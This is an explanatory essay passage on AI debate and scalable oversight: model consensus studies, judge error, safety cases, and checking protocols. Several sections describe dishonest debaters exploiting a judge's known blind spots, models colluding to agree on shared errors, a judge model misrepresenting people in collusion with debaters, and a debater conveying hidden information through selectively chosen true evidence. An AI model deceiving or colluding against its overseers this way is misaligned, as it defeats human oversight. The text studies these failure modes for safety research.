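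The experts' stated confidence did little to show when they were wrong. If high confidence counts as 75%, a highly confident expert has a squared error of about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The measured averages were around 0.1 for right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones, so the experts must often have been highly confident in both cases.

When AI models discuss a question without a judge, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right or that arguments persuaded them. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. The models converged mostly because they reconsidered or saw one another's answers, and the arguments added little.

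A group can also give a wrong final answer after one of its members has found the right one. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of small models worked on a set of hard arithmetic problems. For 53.0% of them, at least one member found the right answer, but the team's final answer was right for only 20.7%.

Agreement among models is more useful for saving computation than for showing that an answer is correct. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a statistical stopping rule based on how closely the models agree, and presents it only as a way to avoid unnecessary rounds. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), groups that stopped at the first unanimous answer needed fewer than two rounds on average. When they stopped before the last round, their accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%, depending on the subject. A stricter rule, which stopped only when a statistical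 test left a single plausible answer, settled fewer questions but with higher accuracy.

Seeking agreement beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost to it by about 3 points with stronger ones. Stronger judges can learn from a dispute, and early agreement deprives them of that information.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason honestly. They argue that debate is just as vulnerable without this assumption. But a dishonest expert has an easier task when agreement ends the discussion, because it can refuse to change its answer while an honest partner, told to keep an open mind, looks for merit in its arguments. In a debate, the honest side at least has a reason to keep attacking those arguments.

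The experiment did not train the experts. If developers rewarded them for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts, both would earn the reward even if they shared an error, and neither would gain by exposing it. The 2018 proposal used zero-sum payoffs to prevent this kind of collusion.

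## Whether the final check can bear the weight

Somebody has to decide whether the final claim in a debate is true. The theorems about debate mostly assume that the judge decides this correctly. If the judge is wrong, the debate can reach a wrong verdict even when the rules are good and both debaters argue honestly and efficiently.

### Errors that more judges cannot fix

A random error is one the same judge might not make again, such as misreading a number when tired. A systematic error is one the judge would repeat and other people would probably share. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of judging a leaf claim correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote of 11 people is then right about 99% of the time. But if 80% of people share a misconception about the claim, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time.

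Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. A systematic error rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the model learns to give it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to help people check AI models. It concludes that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, while the evaluators' biases remain.

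### From 1% of clauses to 95% of contracts

Suppose a contract is sound only if each of its clauses is sound. Alice correctly says the contract is sound, and Bob dishonestly says it is not. Bob may pick any clause for the judge to check. The judge is right about 99% of clauses but always misjudges the other 1%, and Bob knows which ones. Bob wins if the contract contains even one clause that the judge wrongly considers faulty.

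| Clauses in the contract | Chance that Bob can win against a sound contract |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a program had picked the clause at random, the judge would have been wrong only 1% of the time.

Alice can exploit the same weakness if she writes the contract herself. If she can choose among 100 harmful changes, and the judge has a 1% chance of overlooking each one, there is a 63% chance that she can find one the judge will approve. Bob may lose even if he points to the harmful clause. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same pattern in AI-generated research, because training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

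Debaters are likely to know the judge's weak points. Doubly-efficient debate requires them to predict human answers accurately, and a debater who can do that can also predict where people will make mistakes.

The errors in the table would also occur without debate. People who checked all 300 clauses would still reject 95% of sound contracts, because one mistaken objection is enough to reject a contract. In this example, debate leads to the same wrong verdict with much less work.

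### Twenty bits and one bad gate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must inspect, in the question and transcript combined, to always reach the right verdict.

If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach any of those bits. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places, so 20 bits can lead to about a million places. A question of a million bits therefore needs about 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem in PSPACE. They also prove that the only other problems with this property are ones a computer could solve with a short hint for each question length. Letting the judge choose queries at random, and be wrong up to a third of the time, would save at most about three queries.

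The protocol applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to decide the debate, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes.

This works if everyone knows how the judge calculates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot use, or when the calculation includes questions about human values. Most of the 20 bits only identify where the judge should look, so the 20 bits are not 20 separate human judgements.

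The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a computation has a million logic gates and the judge always misjudges exactly one of them. If that gate affects the final answer, Alice can give a false output there and calculate everything else correctly. Bob points to the false output, the judge approves it, and Alice wins with a wrong answer.

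### Proofs that work for any judge

Nobody can write out a person's judgement as a list of steps. Debate theorists therefore look for proofs that relativise, meaning that they still hold when all parties can question the same black box, whatever answers it gives. The basic proof for debate relativises because it doesn't depend on how the box works. Alice and Bob take turns choosing how to continue, and the judge asks the box the final question.

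Checking methods that rely on polynomials do not relativise. Treating people as a black box changes how many systems a protocol needs and how they must behave:

| Problems to solve | If the computation is fully known | If it consults a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One system | Two competing systems |
| NEXP | Two systems that cannot communicate with each other | Two competing systems, with cross-examination |

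The requirement is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Chen and colleagues showed that a single system can be enough for some computations that consult people. Treating the judge as a black box also has a drawback, because the minimum number of questions that Li and colleagues proved depends on that assumption.

A relativising proof holds for every black box, including one that gives wrong answers, so it does not solve the problem of judge error. It guarantees that the debate reproduces the result of asking people every question, and in the contract example that result is usually wrong.

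### What the safety case assumes about people

Buhl and colleagues separate these two problems in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. They use M for the full process that a debate shortens. In M, every possible argument and reply would be written out, and judges would decide every branch. A developer has to show that debate gives almost the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true.

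The second part depends on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input. Because training takes so many debates, they expect the judges to be AI models that imitate people. The people may be wrong, and the models may not imitate them accurately.

Developers could measure the first gap by holding trial debates on mathematics and comparing the verdicts with known answers. But people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly. Where no answers are known, developers can test for familiar biases but may miss others. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable, and Buhl and colleagues do not know where to set that limit.

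*Can we trust the judge?* proposes using signal detection theory for such tests. This method from psychology separately measures how well a judge tells true claims from false ones and how readily the judge accepts claims of either kind. The distinction is useful because a judge who is too trusting and one who is too suspicious may have the same error rate but favour different debaters.

The second gap could arise if the model imitating people misrepresented them on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model could do this, but they doubt that arguing it is incapable will work for very capable models.

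They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. To make it easier, they limit the system to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less. But safety researchers may want a new safety method to work, which could bias their judgement of these questions.

The plan also limits the damage from errors by running the AI agent in an isolated data centre that developers reset after each task, so a few wrong answers should not cause a disaster. Developers would put each finished research paper through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. Repeated debates help against random errors, but a false claim that exploits a shared misconception can pass every time.

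### Letting the critic overrule the judge

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. It adds one rule to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. After seeing the original question, Bob chooses a set of questions that make up no more than ε of the total. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

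If Alice relies on something that people wrongly believe, Bob can correct their answer. He can also abuse this rule by changing correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds up even when he does. In theory, when both have unlimited computing power, she wins only if she has such an argument.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob change ten answers. If Alice relies on 66 of 99 papers and needs a majority, he can reduce her support to 56, and she still wins. If her case requires all 300 clauses of a contract to be sound, he can defeat it by changing one answer. She then can't prove that the contract is sound, but she also can't use the judge's mistakes to pass off a faulty one.

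Bob's set of questions may be too large to write down. UK AISI suggests cross-examination instead. A copy of Bob from the start of the debate, called Cliff, would decide whether to reject each question as it comes up. The judge can put sample questions to Cliff to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

The rule also depends on which questions the fraction is measured over. If it covers the questions people normally answer, a person could be right 99% of the time and still be wrong most of the time as a judge, because trained debaters may bring the judge almost nothing but the difficult 1%. If it covers the questions trained debaters ask, developers can at least collect those questions, but they have much less reason to believe that people answer 99% of them correctly.

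One reader pointed out that if the range of questions is very broad, any specialised subject is a tiny part of it, so Bob could change every answer relevant to the debate without exceeding his limit. Alice would then lose even with excellent evidence.

Another problem is how to choose ε when nobody knows the right answers. Developers could give some of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time, and see how often they disagree with the usual judges. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method gives the most protection that still allows useful progress, which may be less than developers need.

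### Questions that do not break down

Even a judge who never errs on small claims is of little use if the original question does not break down into such claims. One obstacle to breaking it down is expert intuition built from many cases. Buhl and colleagues expect this to matter in AI research, where good taste in choosing projects may be hard to justify by deduction.

Pieces of evidence can also share a flaw, like the nine studies that relied on the same faulty data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may not work for research tasks that are hard to judge, because it has no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

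Some claims make no sense out of context. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Missing context also makes it easier for a debater to switch between two meanings of a word, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not penalize it. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

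Other questions, such as whether a childhood treatment affects health in old age, need an experiment that takes decades. Debaters can agree on which experiment would settle the question, but they cannot supply its result.

Defenders of debate reply that the judge does not have to understand the whole subject. Someone from 1800 would not need to understand electronics to accept that a voice could cross an ocean in under a second. They would only need to find the case for it more plausible than the case against. The honest debater could also start with small cases where the judge's existing beliefs fail, and explain the alternative later. But this takes time, and if the debate stops early, a false answer that fits what the judge already believes will have the advantage.

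A second reply is to have software do more of the checking, as Lean does for proofs. This helps in engineering and mathematics but much less in philosophy, where people often disagree about whether a precise description captures the question.

The debate could also end with the conclusion that a question is beyond the judge's ability to decide. Someone who knows only Newtonian physics cannot predict what happens near the speed of light. But a debater could show them that nobody had tested their theory at such speeds, so they should not trust its predictions there. This avoids some errors but leaves questions unanswered, which developers may not accept if competitors use AI systems that answer everything.

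### Accepting only what passes a test

The September 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues treats the person as a checker who makes mistakes. A single AI system answers a person's questions and defends its claim, so this is not a debate protocol. Only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence, so the system's explanations do not count, however persuasive they are.

Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists ten requirements the schedule must meet, then repeatedly draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 10% chance of finding it. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails.

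The protocol uses two limits for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, here 0.9. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. Together they give the highest chance that a false claim passes in practice:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q̄. If the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the evidence has to reach 20. The proof holds even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything that happened before.

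If the organiser has a 99% chance of doing each check correctly, q̄ is 0.901 and acceptance takes 29 passed checks. But a conflict-free schedule must also pass all 29, and its chance of doing so is only guaranteed to be at least about 75%, even if the AI system answers perfectly. In this small example, it would be easier to check all ten requirements once. Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error.

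Zhang and colleagues consider a person checking a claimed product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Freivalds' test multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With the same effort, the person can run this test five times or do the whole multiplication once.

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a correct one |
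|---|---|---|
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Only the five tests meet the chosen targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. This result depends on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets. Zhang and colleagues tested their ideas only in simulations where a second language model played the person, so they did not measure how reliably people do such checks.

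The same trade-off affects the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, in which Alice must win every one of about 190 runs. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaf claims, an honest Alice has about a 15% chance of winning them all. Developers would have to allow her a few losses, which would also help a dishonest Alice.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers systematic errors only if someone can justify the value of c for every check, whatever the AI system says. A judge who is always wrong about the same 1% of claims does not meet this condition with c = 0.99, because the judge has no chance of checking those claims correctly. The random draws still help because they prevent the AI system from choosing which requirement the judge checks. The judge can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random.

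### A right verdict that reveals too much

Even a judge who makes no mistakes controls only the verdict. Another September 2026 paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue), examines what else a judge can learn from a debate. There are usually several accurate ways to defend a true answer, and a debater with its own aim can choose among them.

They give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater shows that it is, but selects evidence that also suggests the damage was caused by neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, and the debater may have had a reason to make the judge believe this explanation or to reveal something confidential. The debater can do this without saying anything false, and the verdict on the bridge is still correct.

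Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states probabilities. The protocol has to tolerate small inaccuracies because honest estimates also vary, so a debater can convey some extra information without reducing its chance of winning. The amount may be tiny in one round but can add up over a long debate.

As a partial remedy, Bob can challenge a pattern across several rounds as well as a single statement. This exposes deviations that all point the same way, even if each is too small to challenge alone. Challenges that span more rounds catch smaller deviations but give the judge more to check. The proof covers only the one strategy studied, and it does not show that the transcript is safe to share.
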